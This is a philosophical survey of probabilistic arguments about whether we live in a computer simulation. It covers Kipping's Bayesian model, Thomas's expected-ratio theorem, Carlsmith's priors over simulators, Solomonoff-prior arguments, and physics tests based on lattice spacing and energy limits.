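Chalmers puts the probability that we live in a simulation at 25% or more. Harris (2023), in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, attributes a figure of about 20% to a 2005 essay by Bostrom. Bostrom now speaks only of a "substantial probability", partly because a number would suggest false precision. Schwitzgebel, in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, gives a probability between 0.1% and 1%.

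Much of the disagreement is about consciousness. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith suspects that experience depends on electrical oscillations in living neurons, which a computer could represent without having. Chalmers answers that a computer's parts do affect one another, so a simulation can reproduce the pattern of the oscillations, and that pattern may be what matters for experience. He adds that a simulated brain need not be a perfect copy, because real neurons are noisy and human thought cannot depend on whether one of them fires a millionth of a billionth of a second late.

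Chalmers argues that even a doubter should give a 10% chance that conscious simulated people are possible and a 10% chance that somebody will make them in large numbers. If these are independent, there is a 1% chance that most people like us live in simulations. In *Simulation Scenarios*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) disputes the 10% figures and denies that there are good reasons to think a mind could run on any suitable material.

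Chalmers is right that small doubts about each obstacle leave a probability worth noticing. But we can take a hypothesis seriously without giving it a probability of 10%. Someone who gave each of two obstacles a 1% chance of failing would end up at one in 10,000, and the simulation argument would not show that this was a mistake.

### Kipping's even odds

In *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* (2020), the astronomer David Kipping tries to avoid drawn-out argument by comparing two hypotheses. The first, which merges extinction and disinterest, is that nobody ever runs simulations with conscious inhabitants. The second is that somebody does. He gives each a prior probability of 1/2.

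On the rival hypothesis, Kipping supposes that an unsimulated civilisation creates λ simulated worlds. Some of their inhabitants create λ worlds of their own, and so on until the computing power runs out. If k worlds create others, they create λk worlds between them, and adding the original makes λk + 1. The fraction of worlds that create none is

$$1-\frac{k}{\lambda k+1}\approx\frac{\lambda-1}{\lambda}$$

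when k is large. The evidence is that our world has created no simulations. This has probability 1 if nobody ever runs them, so the Bayes factor for the simulating hypothesis is (λ − 1)/λ.

If λ is 100, the Bayes factor is 0.99, and even prior odds become posterior odds of 99 to 100 for the simulating hypothesis. If that hypothesis is true, the original civilisation has created simulations, so a world that has created none must be simulated. The probability that we live in a simulation is therefore 99/199, or about 49.7%. A larger λ brings it closer to one half, which Kipping calls the most generous probability we can give to living in a simulation.

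The figure comes almost entirely from the prior of 1/2, as other priors show.

| Prior probability that somebody runs simulations | Probability that we live in one, if λ = 100 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% |
| 1/3 | 33.1% |
| 1/2 | 49.7% |
| 90% | 89.9% |

Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?* reports that Bostrom called Kipping's use of indifference "rather shaky", since we could equally well give one third each to extinction, disinterest and simulation, or divide the possibilities in some other way and get any result we like. The box factory example has the same problem. Kipping himself thinks a prior of 1/2 may be too high for such an elaborate hypothesis and appeals to Occam's razor against it. Schwarz, who gives sceptical hypotheses a negligible prior, would end with a negligible probability that we are simulated. Magnelli (2024), in *There is no "probability" we are simulated*,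 concludes that nobody can assign a sensible probability to the simulation hypothesis.

Kipping's treatment of the evidence is also open to question. He classifies each world by its whole history, but we know only that we have not created simulations *yet*, which was once true of the original civilisation too. With this weaker evidence the Bayes factor would be 1. Kipping obtains the same factor when he assumes only that we exist, and the probability that we live in base reality is then

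$$\frac12+\frac{1}{2(N_{\text{sim}}+1)}$$

where $N_{\text{sim}}$ is the number of simulated worlds. With 1,000 of them, this is 50.05%, so the change makes little difference.

The probability that we live in a simulation depends heavily on the choice between SSA and SIA. Kipping gives our existence a probability of 1 on both hypotheses, as a follower of SSA would. SIA instead weights each hypothesis by the number of people in our position that it implies. If the simulation hypothesis implies 1,000 simulations, each with as many people as the original world, SIA turns even prior odds into 1,001 to 1 in its favor, and the probability that we live in a simulation becomes 1,000/1,002, or 99.8%. Someone who accepts Kipping's prior but uses SIA can therefore reject his conclusion.

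### The expected ratio

Teruji Thomas (2024) argues in *Simulation Expectation* that we are much more likely than not to live in a simulation, even if our descendants will probably never run one. The usual argument requires evidence that simulated people greatly outnumber unsimulated ones. But if we live in a simulation, we have never observed base reality and have little idea how many people it contains. Thomas therefore asks what we should expect if we suppose that we are not simulated, in which case the world is roughly as it seems.

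Let r be the ratio of simulated to unsimulated people in some reference class, such as people who live on minor variants of twenty-first-century Earth. Thomas assumes that if all you know is that you belong to the class and that the ratio is r, the odds that you are simulated are r to 1. It follows that, if you know only that you belong to the class,

$$\frac{P(\text{simulated})}{P(\text{unsimulated})}\ \ge\ \sum_r r\times P(r\mid\text{unsimulated})$$

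The right-hand side is the expected ratio, the average of the possible ratios weighted by how probable each would be if we were unsimulated. It can be high even when the actual ratio is probably zero.

Suppose that if we are unsimulated, there is a 0.1% chance that simulated people outnumber unsimulated people by a million to one, and otherwise there are no simulated people. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is then 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000, and the odds that we are simulated must match it. If being unsimulated in a universe full of simulations has a weight of 1, being unsimulated in a universe without simulations has a weight of 999, because it is 999 times as probable. Being simulated has a weight of a million, because of the million-to-one ratio. The odds that we are simulated are therefore a million to 1 + 999, or 1,000 to 1. Allowing other ways of being simulated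 would raise the odds, so the theorem gives only a minimum.

Carlsmith accepts the mathematics but objects to the 0.1%. The lesson of the simulation argument is that we are very unlikely to be among the few unsimulated people in a universe full of simulated ones. Carlsmith argues that someone who has learned this should not keep giving that situation its earlier probability. We could instead hold fixed the *overall* probability that simulated people outnumber unsimulated people by a million to one.

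| What has a probability of 0.1% | Unsimulated, no simulations | Unsimulated, with simulations | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million-to-one ratio, if we are unsimulated | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 99.9% |
| A million-to-one ratio, overall | 99.9% | 0.0000001% | 0.1% |

Both rows satisfy Thomas's theorem. In the lower row, the probability of a million-to-one ratio, given that we are unsimulated, is only about one in a billion. The expected ratio is therefore 1/1,000, and the odds that we live in a simulation are also 1 to 1,000.

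A drawback of Carlsmith's reply is that if we are unsimulated, we must be almost certain that our descendants will not run huge numbers of simulations, however able and willing they seem. Similarly, a follower of SSA expects a boulder to swerve because the alternative is the creation of a trillion people. The cases are alike because, if 0.1% is the prior probability of a universe full of simulations, SSA gives the lower row of the table and SIA gives the upper one. Thomas does not appeal to SIA, but a person who starts with ordinary estimates of what our descendants might do, and treats them as estimates for an unsimulated world, reaches the same result as SIA. Given the theorem, the dispute is therefore about which probability we should hold fixed, and a person who finds near-certainty of being simulated absurd can reasonably take that absurdity as a reason to revise the estimate.

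Thomas raises the further difficulty that we know more about ourselves than that we belong to the reference class. For example, we seem to know that the universe is vast and mostly lifeless. Simulators would need fewer resources to create a small world that only *looked* vast, so if ours really is vast, that is evidence against a simulation. One reply is that our evidence consists only of how the universe appears, which would be the same either way. Another is that when the odds of being simulated are high, we do not know that the universe is vast. Thomas tentatively defends this second reply but admits to having no compelling argument for it.

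A 2021 working paper, also called *Simulation Expectation*, shows how much the extra evidence could matter. If α is the Bayes factor that it provides for being simulated, and it multiplies the expected ratio by β, the odds are at least

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\times E(r\mid\text{unsimulated})$$

where the expected ratio now takes all our evidence into account. If that ratio is 1,000 and β is 1, evidence that favours an unsimulated world by 100 to 1 reduces the minimum odds from 1,000 to 10. We could guard against this by writing more of what we know into the definition of the class, but then fewer simulated people would belong to it, and the expected ratio would fall.

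### If we built simulations ourselves

Bostrom and the philosopher Preston Greene have both held that running such simulations ourselves should make us confident that we live in one. Kipping's model supports them. If we succeeded, we would rule out the hypothesis that nobody runs simulations, leaving only worlds that create others. One of these is the original, and the rest are simulated. In the model, the probability that ours is the original is $\lambda/N_{\text{sim}}$, which is tiny when there are many layers of simulation.

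Thomas disagrees. Suppose people in base reality create 100 worlds, each of which creates 100 more, and the process stops. Only 100 of the 10,100 simulated worlds create simulations, whereas the unsimulated world certainly does. Finding simulations in our own world would then be about 100 times as likely if we were unsimulated as if we were simulated.

In this example, once we know that our world has created simulations, there are 101 worlds it could be, and 100 of them are simulated. The odds that we are simulated are then 100 to 1, whatever we believed before. Kipping starts from about even odds, so for him the discovery raises the probability to about 99%. Someone who follows Thomas's method and thinks that an unsimulated civilisation has a 50% chance of doing all this starts from an expected ratio of 5,050 to 1, so for that person the discovery lowers the odds. Thomas is therefore right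 that the discovery need not raise the odds, though in this example they remain high.

The number of layers of simulation matters too. If simulated people could never run simulations, running one would prove that we were in base reality. Bostrom notes that simulators could stop the people they simulate from using too much computing power. If they did, most civilisations might be simulated ones that never run simulations with conscious inhabitants. Carroll points out that this would be odd, since the argument began by assuming that people like us could run such simulations. Kipping replies that people in these worlds could still build impressive simulations without conscious inhabitants, and so might come to believe that simulations with conscious inhabitants were possible.

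We might also be unable to tell whether we had succeeded in creating simulations. Thomas notes that we would see computers running but have no direct access to what was happening inside them. If our evidence is only that our world *appears* to contain simulations, it is not clear why that evidence should be more likely in a simulated world than in an unsimulated one.

Harris calls the evidence from a successful simulation "equivocal". It supports the hypothesis that we live in a simulation whose makers allow further simulations, and counts against the hypothesis that we live in one whose makers do not. But Harris thinks makers would probably forbid further simulations, because each layer adds to the demands on the computers below it. If those computers became overloaded, everyone who depended on them could cease to exist.

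Harris uses this danger to argue that posthuman civilisations would have little interest in running simulations. None can be sure that it is unsimulated, so each has reason to fear that running simulations will lead to its own destruction. Abundant computing power would not remove the fear, since a computation that uses a tiny share of the resources inside a simulation may use a large share of those available to the people running it. Even if a civilisation's own simulations used little computing power, their inhabitants might create more, and so on until the computers failed or somebody at a lower level shut everything down. Harris contrasts this with nuclear weapons and climate change, where each country may gain by acting recklessly whatever the others do, whereas a civilisation that refrains from running simulations protects itself whether or not others do the same. Harris concludes that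 it is premature to assign a high probability to our living in a simulation, but does not claim that we are outside one.

This is a good reason to expect caution, but the argument would defeat itself if everyone followed it. There would then be no simulations, and a civilisation that worked this out would have nothing to fear from running one. Greene noticed a similar instability in the decision about whether to run simulations. A more serious problem is the number of simulations that a few exceptions could produce. If each simulating civilisation runs a trillion simulations, and only one posthuman civilisation in a billion is reckless enough to do so, there are still 1,000 simulated histories for every posthuman civilisation. Harris would have to show that posthuman civilisations almost never make an exception, which is a much stronger claim than that they are usually cautious.

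## Priors over simulators and what they would simulate

Bostrom counts people whose experiences are like ours, but no two people have exactly the same experiences. Carlsmith thinks the usual versions of the simulation argument go wrong because of this difference, and that repairing them requires assigning probabilities to various kinds of simulator.

### Squids and bookshelves

Suppose you wake up in a white room. A sign says that Bob has created ten people in such rooms, nine of them simulated, and has written a number drawn from a hat on each person's hand. Yours is 3. If you believe the sign, you should be about 90% confident that you are simulated, because a randomly drawn number is not evidence either way. Now suppose the sign says that the nine simulated people are squids and the tenth person is human. If the sign is true and you see that you have human hands, you are not simulated.

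Carlsmith then imagines that humans are alone in a finite universe and will run vast numbers of simulations, but that a world government allows only simulations of squids. Some of the squids will live on planets like the early Earth and expect to build simulations themselves. The simulated squids will greatly outnumber the unsimulated humans, but anyone who believes this story and has human hands should conclude that they are unsimulated.

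The ancestor simulations that Bostrom describes are similar. Future historians may try to recreate our century, but they will have lost most of the details, such as which books are on your shelves. Your ordinary description of the world includes a person who sees exactly those books. If you add a future full of simulations, none of them contains anyone with that shelf, so you know which person in the description you are, just as the human among the squids does.

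Carlsmith does not believe that a bookshelf can prove this. He imagines a scientist about to press a button that will create nine simulated copies of her, each with exactly her present experiences. She should be about 90% confident that she is a copy. Suppose her scanner can't reproduce the random specks of light in her visual field, so each copy sees different specks. She could pick one speck and argue that since no copy will see it, she must be the original. But every copy could argue the same way about its own specks. It would also be odd if a student's note saying that the scanner now copies the specks correctly reduced her confidence that she was the original from 100% to 10%.

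### Worlds with the same structure

The scientist mistakenly considers only a world in which the original sees her specks, when there are other worlds in which a copy sees them. To correct this, Carlsmith asks what priors we should have had before we observed anything.

Suppose we know that a world contains one original twenty-first century and one realistic simulation of it, with the same number of people in each. Someone in this world owns a particular set of books. Nothing about the books suggests whether their owner is in the original century or the simulated one, so the two possibilities deserve about the same prior. Your observations occur once in either case, and the total number of people is the same, so SSA and SIA agree that seeing the books leaves the odds at 1 to 1.

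If there are nine simulations, there are ten worlds to compare. In world A the books are in the original century, and in worlds B₁ to B₉ they are in one of the simulations. If all ten have the same prior, they also have the same posterior, and since probabilities cannot add up to more than 1,

$$P(A)+9\,P(A)\le 1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad P(A)\le\tfrac{1}{10}$$

Someone who gives world A a probability of 5% must give the other nine a total of 45%, and someone who gives it 1% must give them 9%. Either person can give the rest to worlds in which nobody runs simulations. This constraint limits how confident we can be that we are the original people in a world full of simulations, but it does not show that we are probably simulated.

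The priors need not be equal. If there are N simulations, and the books are x times as likely to be in the original century as in any particular simulation, the odds that we are simulated are N to x. With 1,000 simulations and an x of 10, the odds are 100 to 1.

The same reasoning applies to the squids. In one possible world, humans simulate squids, who wrongly expect to simulate some third animal. In another, some other animal simulates humans, who wrongly expect to simulate squids. If these worlds deserve similar priors, the law about squids should not reassure anybody. Carlsmith accepts this result, though less confidently than in the case of the books. To accept it, we need an opinion about which kinds of creature run simulations and what false evidence they give the people inside.

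Sometimes there is no matching world to compare. Suppose the government will allow only simulations of people who are much happier and better looking than we are. If we are simulated under a similar policy, our simulators are much less happy and good-looking than we are. To judge how likely that is, we would need to know how happy people tend to be across all possible worlds. Happiness varies continuously, so the principle of indifference is no more help here than it was with the box factory. Carlsmith concludes that comparing structures is only one way of finding reasonable priors.

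Large numbers can also make evidence irrelevant. Suppose scientists find strong evidence that the universe is finite and contains no other life, that no computer could simulate a brain, and that an asteroid is about to kill everyone. Now imagine a second world, where an enormous civilisation runs a trillion trillion simulations of planets whose scientists find the same evidence. Unless our prior for the second world is more than a trillion trillion times lower than our prior for the first, we should believe that we are simulated despite the evidence. Carlsmith sees the same danger here as in Pascal's mugging. We can avoid it by using his repair only to compare worlds with equal numbers of people. The repair seems sound within that limit, but then it can't help us decide whether our world contains simulations.

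### Trusting the evidence about computers

Birch (2012), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, argues that Bostrom trusts our evidence selectively. He says Bostrom must assume that we have good evidence about the limits of computation, since Bostrom uses physics and computer science to show that future civilisations could run huge numbers of simulations. He says Bostrom must also assume that none of our evidence bears on whether we are simulated.

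Bostrom defends the second assumption by comparing being simulated to carrying a stretch of DNA that 60% of people have and that has no visible effects. Someone who knows only this should be 60% confident of carrying it. If the DNA turned people's hair red, they could check in a mirror instead of relying on the 60% figure. Similarly, if our evidence shows that we have physical hands, we should not base our confidence that we are simulated on the fraction of people who are. Birch points out that we seem to know at least as much about our hands as about the limits of computation.

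Bostrom replies that our evidence about computers can mislead us in this way only if we are already in a simulation. If we are not, the evidence is sound, and one of his three options must be true. Birch answers that this does not tell us how confident to be that we are simulated. If you hear that 60% of people carry the DNA, but also that only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure, you have reason to believe the 60% only if you have reason to think you are a non-carrier. In that case, you have other evidence about whether you carry the DNA and should use that.

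How confident you should be that you are a carrier depends on what carriers hear. Suppose 60 people in 100 are carriers, and that all the non-carriers but only one carrier in ten hear the figure of 60%. Then 40 non-carriers and 6 carriers hear it, so only 13% of the people who hear it are carriers. If all the carriers heard it, the proportion would be 60%. In the same way, we can learn little from evidence of powerful computers about whether we are simulated unless we have some idea how often simulators would give people such evidence. Thomas offers his theorem as a way round Birch's objection, because it uses the evidence about computers only on the supposition that we are unsimulated. But the difficulty remains for the rest of our evidence, and how serious it is depends on the simulators.

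Chalmers (2022), in *Online Appendices for Reality+*, argues that a simulated person can learn something about the outside world, because if our world can support simulations, so can any world that contains ours. Birch responds to this kind of argument that simulators could make powerful computers *seem* possible by simulating one person who reads about them. Nobody would have to build or simulate such a computer, and simulating that one reader might take a machine the size of a galaxy in the outside world. Birch thinks a simulated person could be sure only that somebody had run at least one simulation.

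Chalmers also argues that we are probably in a simulation whether or not our evidence about computers is badly misleading. If it is, a simulation is the most likely reason. If it isn't, the original argument applies. Carlsmith doubts both steps. Our scientists might be wrong about computing power, or we might be deceived in some other way. And if we trust our ordinary picture of the world completely, we have to trust all of it, which includes our not being simulated.

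Birch allows one exception to his argument, which he takes from Elga. If you have an exact simulated duplicate in the same world, you share all your beliefs about that world, and they are equally true for both of you. You can then doubt which one you are without doubting your physics. But if you knew that bananas looked a different colour to the duplicate, you could no longer trust your own beliefs about their colour. Birch thinks simulators would be very unlikely to produce exact duplicates of us. We would therefore need a reason to think that simulators usually show people the true laws of physics, and Birch does not believe we have one.

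Still, there is some reason to expect simulated worlds to resemble the simulators' world. Most novels and films are set in worlds much like the ones their makers live in, and simulators studying their own past would presumably copy their own physics. Carlsmith mentions considerations like these, but thinks that people who take the simulation argument seriously are often too confident that their science would be right about base reality even if they were simulated.

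Schwarz asks whether the simulation argument undermines itself, since its conclusion seems to cast doubt on the methods behind its premises. If simulated tables are real tables, as Chalmers believes, our methods may be reliable about the things around us and unreliable only when we use them to conclude that nothing more exists. The evidence about computers concerns things around us, so the argument can use it without contradiction. Godfrey-Smith grants that a person could suspect they were in a simulation and still trust their memory, but asks what reason they would have to trust it if hidden agents with unknown motives control the simulation. Crawford (2013), in *Freak Observers and the Simulation Argument*, goes further and denies that evidence of this sort can support the argument at all.

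### A sum over aims

To find the probability of our observations if we are simulated, we have to average over what the simulators might be trying to do. If S is the hypothesis that we are simulated, E is our evidence, and a stands for a possible aim,

$$P(E\mid S)=\sum_a P(a\mid S)\,P(E\mid a,S)$$

P(a | S) is the probability that a simulated person is in a simulation with aim a. The following figures are invented to show how the sum works.

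| Aim | Share of simulated people | Chance that such a person has experiences like ours | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying the simulators' own past | 10% | 1/10 | 0.01 |
| Entertainment | 30% | 1/1,000 | 0.0003 |
| Anything else | 60% | 1/1,000,000 | 0.0000006 |

The products add up to about 0.0103. If 1 in 20 unsimulated people has experiences like ours, the Bayes factor is 0.05/0.0103, or about 4.9 in favour of being unsimulated. Given our experiences, if we are simulated, there is a 97% chance that the simulators are studying their past.

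The answer depends almost entirely on the share of people in historical simulations. Lowering that share to 1% and moving the difference to "anything else" raises the Bayes factor to about 38 in favour of being unsimulated. Raising the share to 60% gives a factor of 1.2 in favour of being simulated.

The shares count people, not simulators, so a few simulators that make many people can matter more than all the rest. If only one simulator in a thousand studied the past, but each of these made a million times as many people as each of the others, about 99.9% of simulated people would be in historical simulations.

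Chalmers expects simulators to run simulations for the same sorts of reasons we do, such as science, engineering and prediction. If simulating whole universes took few resources, scientists could simulate many with different laws to learn what kinds of universe are possible. This motive is plausible, but it may not make our experiences likely, because most of those universes might contain nobody like us.

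Godfrey-Smith accepts a 10% probability that simulated people could have roughly human experiences, but thinks the chance that somebody would make billions of them in enough detail is far below 1%. The simulators would have to include every hot shower, skateboard crash and lungful of smoke. He argues that feasibility and motive are connected, because a harder project would need more committed simulators. They would also have to be willing to include all the suffering in our world, such as that caused by malaria.

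He adds that even someone who accepts Chalmers's figure of 25% for the simulation hypothesis would need to know how that probability divides among kinds of simulation. For example, a person deciding whether to donate to protect a forest they will never visit would want to know how likely the simulation is to include the forest.

Schwitzgebel takes this worry seriously and suggests that a simulation might contain a single city, with false news from elsewhere and false memories for anyone who returns from a trip. Chalmers doubts that simulators could save much work this way. If he comes back to New York with detailed memories of San Francisco, something had to generate them, and the obvious way is to simulate San Francisco. Telephone calls and webcams make it even harder to leave places out. He concedes that a very small simulation might work if it contained only one person waking up and ended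 before they thought about much. So the difficulty of convincing people like us gives some support to larger simulations, at least among those that last more than a few moments.

### Evidence from our own experience

Schwarz agrees with Huemer that our rich and coherent experiences are evidence against a simulation, because "most" programs that generate experiences would produce poorer and more chaotic ones. One might reply that simulators would want their people to have rich experiences. Schwarz asks why we are entitled to assume this, or even that anybody is running the simulation, since the computers might have formed by chance.

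His question is fair, but it also applies to his own argument. To say that most programs would produce chaos, he has to treat them all as roughly equally likely to run, as they might be if computers formed at random. That is also a prior over what runs simulations. If we had no right to any view about simulators, we could not estimate how likely our experiences would be if we were simulated. Schwarz can concede this and still reject the simulation hypothesis, because his main reason for rejecting it is its low prior.

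Weatherson (2003), in *Are You a Sim?*, raises a different possibility, that our evidence is more than our experience. Some philosophers, called externalists about evidence, hold that a person who sees a dagger has different evidence from a person who hallucinates one, even if neither can tell the difference. Others, following W. V. Quine, take evidence to consist of the stimulation of our sense organs, which a simulated person without real eyes could not have. On either view, an unsimulated person could have evidence that rules out being simulated. (Thomas's difficulty about the vast, lifeless universe is of the same kind.)

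Chalmers believes that simulated people see real tables, but he also has a reply to externalists that does not depend on this. Suppose you learn that half the people in the world, chosen at random, have taken a drug that makes them hallucinate normal surroundings. If you then seem to see a cat, you should be only 50% confident that it is there, even if you really are seeing one. Similarly, if you know that all the zebras in zoos are holograms in nine countries out of ten, seeing a real zebra should not convince you that you live in the tenth. Most externalists accept that such knowledge can defeat the evidence of our senses, and Chalmers argues that knowing that most people like us are simulated would do the same.

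The reply is convincing if we know how many people are simulated. It is less clearly convincing if we only suspect that there may be many, because then we lack the knowledge that was supposed to defeat the evidence of our senses.

Bostrom has pointed out that people who bet against the odds in such cases would soon lose their money. In the discussion below Schwitzgebel (2011), *Bostrom's Response to My Discussion of the Simulation Argument*, a reader gives the externalist answer. If everyone who claims to be Napoleon bets on it, all but one will go broke, but externalists want to give the real Napoleon different advice. This is coherent, though it is hard to see how the real Napoleon could know that the advice applies to him.

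Weatherson also has an objection that does not depend on externalism. Suppose you stubbed your toe last night in a way that almost nobody else has experienced. Define a "suman" as either a human who has had that experience or a simulated person who has not. If 90% of people are simulated, about 90% are sumans. If you set your confidence by these fractions, you will be 90% confident that you are simulated and 90% confident that you are a suman, and so at least 80% confident that you are both. But a simulated suman has not had the experience, and you remember having it.

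We therefore cannot apply indifference to every property we are unsure we have. We need a reason to think that our evidence is neutral about being simulated but not about being a suman. Weatherson adds that lacking a reason to think our evidence favours either side is different from having a reason to think it favours neither. The invented table illustrates this, because ignorance about simulators does not make the Bayes factor 1. Weatherson concludes only that it is not irrational to be confident that we are unsimulated, not that we should be.

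Some people think that their place in history is evidence that they are simulated. *Updating towards the simulation hypothesis because you think about AI*, an online forum post, gives an example. About 100 billion people have lived, so if the creation of superintelligent AI will be one of the most important events in history, it would be surprising to find oneself among the first thousand people trying to influence it. This might be much less surprising if we are simulated. A superintelligent AI might want to learn what other AIs exist in the universe, and so might simulate many histories in which people create one, with extra attention to the people who make the most difference.

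On the post's numbers, the chance of being one of those thousand people is 1 in 100 million if nobody runs simulations. If 1 in 10,000 simulated people lives such a life, the Bayes factor is 10,000 in favour of being simulated. But the post's writer admits that an AI's reasons for running these simulations are the shaky part of the argument, and one reader sees no point in simulating inefficient human minds. Another points out that everyone is unusual in some way. A champion beekeeper could imagine simulators fascinated by beekeeping. If people choose the simulators' aims after looking at their own lives, they are tailoring the hypothesis to the data, and its prior has to fall accordingly.

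Carlsmith adds that being unusual may make little difference to someone who already accepts the simulation argument. He compares a famous president with a janitor, each of whom gives a 60% probability to some obstacle to simulations. If there is no obstacle, future people run a trillion simulations of our whole century, and also a trillion extra simulations of the president for each of those. The janitor already has to give nearly all of the remaining 40% to being simulated, so the president's trillion times more copies affect only the tiny part left for being the original. A follower of SSA could still argue that being the president is evidence against the obstacles, because presidents would make up a larger share of people in a world with so many simulated ones. But that person would also have to accept the doomsday argument, which favours worlds with fewer people.

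### Simulators inside a prior over programs

Solomonoff's prior seems to avoid questions about simulators' aims, because it depends only on program length. A simulated world got a low probability when the comparison was between programs that compute whole worlds, but a program also needs instructions for finding one person's observations.

Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, uses a proposal by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who adds the length of the instructions for picking out an observer to the length of the laws of physics and looks for the shortest total. Leuenberger notes that the human brain may store a petabyte or more, roughly $10^{16}$ bits, and that describing a randomly assembled mind would take about that much information. Describing a person who has actually lived takes far less, because a short program can compute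 the history of the universe and another can pick the person out.

In 2016 the computer scientist Paul Christiano argued that simulators could exploit this. Some short programs compute universes in which intelligent life evolves. The people in one of these universes might work out that somebody elsewhere uses Solomonoff's prior to make an important decision. They could then write that person's past observations, followed by a false continuation, in a place that a short program can easily find. The program that reads from this place would match all the person's data so far. If it were short enough, it would also have a large weight in the person's predictions, and the simulators could use this to influence the decision.

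The direct program has to pick out one person from everything in our universe, while the simulators can concentrate on people whose decisions matter to them. Suppose, with invented figures, that specifying the laws of either universe takes 300 bits. Finding a particular person's data in our universe takes another 200, for a total of 500. In the simulators' universe, finding the place where they write takes 50 and picking out this person's data from everything they have written takes 100, for a total of 450. The simulators' program is then 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion, times as probable as the direct one. If finding their writing takes 180 bits instead of 50, the direct program is 2⁸⁰ times as probable as theirs.

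One reply is that the simulators, like everyone else, would not know these lengths. They would have to guess which programming language the person's prior uses and which places are easy to find in it, and every wrong guess wastes effort. Another reply is that simulators can print a false continuation only a limited number of times. Their program drops out once the next real observation contradicts it, and Solomonoff proved that his method's total expected error is finite, though one well-timed error might still be enough for the simulators.

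Using Solomonoff's prior would also require a computable version. Such a version could penalise programs that take a long time to run, which would count heavily against a program that simulates the evolution of a civilisation. But a program that computes our own universe also takes a long time to run, so it would incur some of the penalty too.

Someone could also accept the conclusion. If the prior is the right guide to belief and gives most of its weight to such simulators, then we should expect them to interfere, and preparing for that would not be a mistake. Most people will find it easier to believe that program length is a poor guide here, particularly since changing the programming language could reverse the odds. If the simulators never interfere, their program prints exactly what the direct program does, so no observation could remove any advantage the simulators' program gets from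 its length.

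## Whether physics can test the simulation hypothesis

A flawless simulation would leave no traces, but ordinary programs round numbers, divide space into blocks and run on machines that need power. Several physicists have asked whether a simulated world would show signs of these limits, or whether anyone could run one at all. Each had to add assumptions about the program and the computer, so a negative result counts only against the simulation hypothesis combined with those assumptions.

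### Looking for a grid

Physicists already simulate tiny regions of the world to calculate how the strong nuclear force holds protons and neutrons together. They replace continuous space and time with a grid of points, in a box a few femtometres across. (A femtometre, $10^{-15}$ metres, is roughly the size of a proton.) Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012), in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, supposed that somebody simulates our universe in the same way on a cubic grid, using the simplest version of the method because early simulations tend to need the least computing power.

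A grid limits how much energy a particle can have. Particles behave like waves, and a shorter wavelength means a higher energy, but a grid cannot represent a wave much shorter than the distance between its points. For a massless particle, Beane and colleagues' equation relates the energy E to the momentum k along each of the grid's three axes:

$$\sinh^2\frac{bE}{2}=\sin^2\frac{bk_x}{2}+\sin^2\frac{bk_y}{2}+\sin^2\frac{bk_z}{2}$$

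Here b is the grid spacing, in units where length is inverse energy, and sinh is a function that increases with its argument. At low energies, the equation gives the same energy in every direction, so nobody would notice the grid. At high energies, the direction matters. Each squared sine is at most 1, and a particle moving along one axis has only one nonzero squared sine, so its energy cannot exceed about 1.76/b. A particle moving along the cube's diagonal has three, so its limit is about 2.63/b.

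Cosmic rays are the most energetic particles we observe, and their number drops sharply at around $10^{20}$ electronvolts. Ordinary physics predicts such a drop because protons above that energy collide with the microwave background and slow down. If the spacing of a simulation's grid were larger than about $10^{-27}$ metres, a trillionth of the size of a proton, the grid would have kept cosmic rays from reaching the energies astronomers observe. Physicists write this limit as 1/b of at least about $10^{11}$ GeV, where b is the spacing and a GeV is a billion electronvolts. If the spacing is close to the limit, the grid itself may cause the drop, and the directions of the most energetic rays should show the symmetry of a cube. If the spacing is much smaller, the microwave background slows the rays before they reach energies where the grid would have a visible effect.

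Beane and colleagues also considered the magnetism of the muon, a heavy relative of the electron, which at the time differed from the theoretical prediction by more than three standard deviations. A grid with 1/b of about $3.6\times10^{7}$ GeV would have explained the difference, but that grid is almost 3,000 times too coarse to be consistent with the cosmic-ray data.

Beane and colleagues point out that physicists already routinely use better methods, which would remove most of the effect on the muon but not the limit on energy. They also argue that simulators with finite resources cannot make the spacing zero, so the people inside could always discover the grid in principle. In practice, the grid may be far too fine to detect. A spacing equal to the Planck length, about $1.6\times10^{-35}$ metres, where physicists expect quantum mechanics and gravity to meet, would be about 60 million times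 smaller than the upper limit on the spacing. Finding a cubic pattern would not prove that there are simulators, because something else could single out directions in space, or space could be a grid that nobody programmed.

### The energy cost of a simulated Earth

The astrophysicist Franco Vazza asks whether anybody could power the computer. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, starts from the principle that information is physical. A computer that erases a bit must release some heat, and the minimum depends on the temperature T at which it does so:

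$$\Delta E\ge k_BT\ln 2$$

where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. At 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the present temperature of the microwave background, this comes to about $2.6\times10^{-16}$ erg per bit. (An erg is a ten-millionth of a joule.) To find the number of bits, Vazza uses a limit that the physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived from the study of black holes. An object with energy E and radius R can contain at most

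$$I_{\max}=\frac{2\pi ER}{\hbar c\ln 2}$$

bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. Multiplying the two gives the minimum energy needed to store a complete description of the object.

| What the computer simulates | Bits | Energy to store them (erg) | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| The visible universe, down to the Planck length | $3.5\times10^{124}$ | $8.9\times10^{108}$ | $3\times10^{30}$ times the energy in the visible universe |
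| The Earth, down to the Planck length | $9.8\times10^{74}$ | $2.6\times10^{59}$ | The mass of over 100,000 Suns, converted to energy |
| The Earth, down to the scale that neutrinos probe | $1.65\times10^{51}$ | $4.3\times10^{35}$ | Two minutes of the Sun's output |

The third case depends on neutrinos, particles that can pass through the whole planet. Detectors have recorded some with energies of about $10^{17}$ electronvolts, which have a wavelength of about $1.2\times10^{-21}$ centimetres. Vazza argues that a simulated Earth must therefore resolve details at least that small throughout its interior. He reduces the number of bits by multiplying it by the square of the ratio of the Planck length to this wavelength.

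An advanced civilisation could store this simulation, but running it is much harder. To follow the neutrinos, the program has to advance in steps of about $4\times10^{-32}$ seconds, the time light takes to cross one wavelength, so one simulated second takes about $2.4\times10^{31}$ steps. Vazza thinks the fastest computer physics allows is a microscopic black hole, which he estimates would need between one million and 100 million years to simulate one second.

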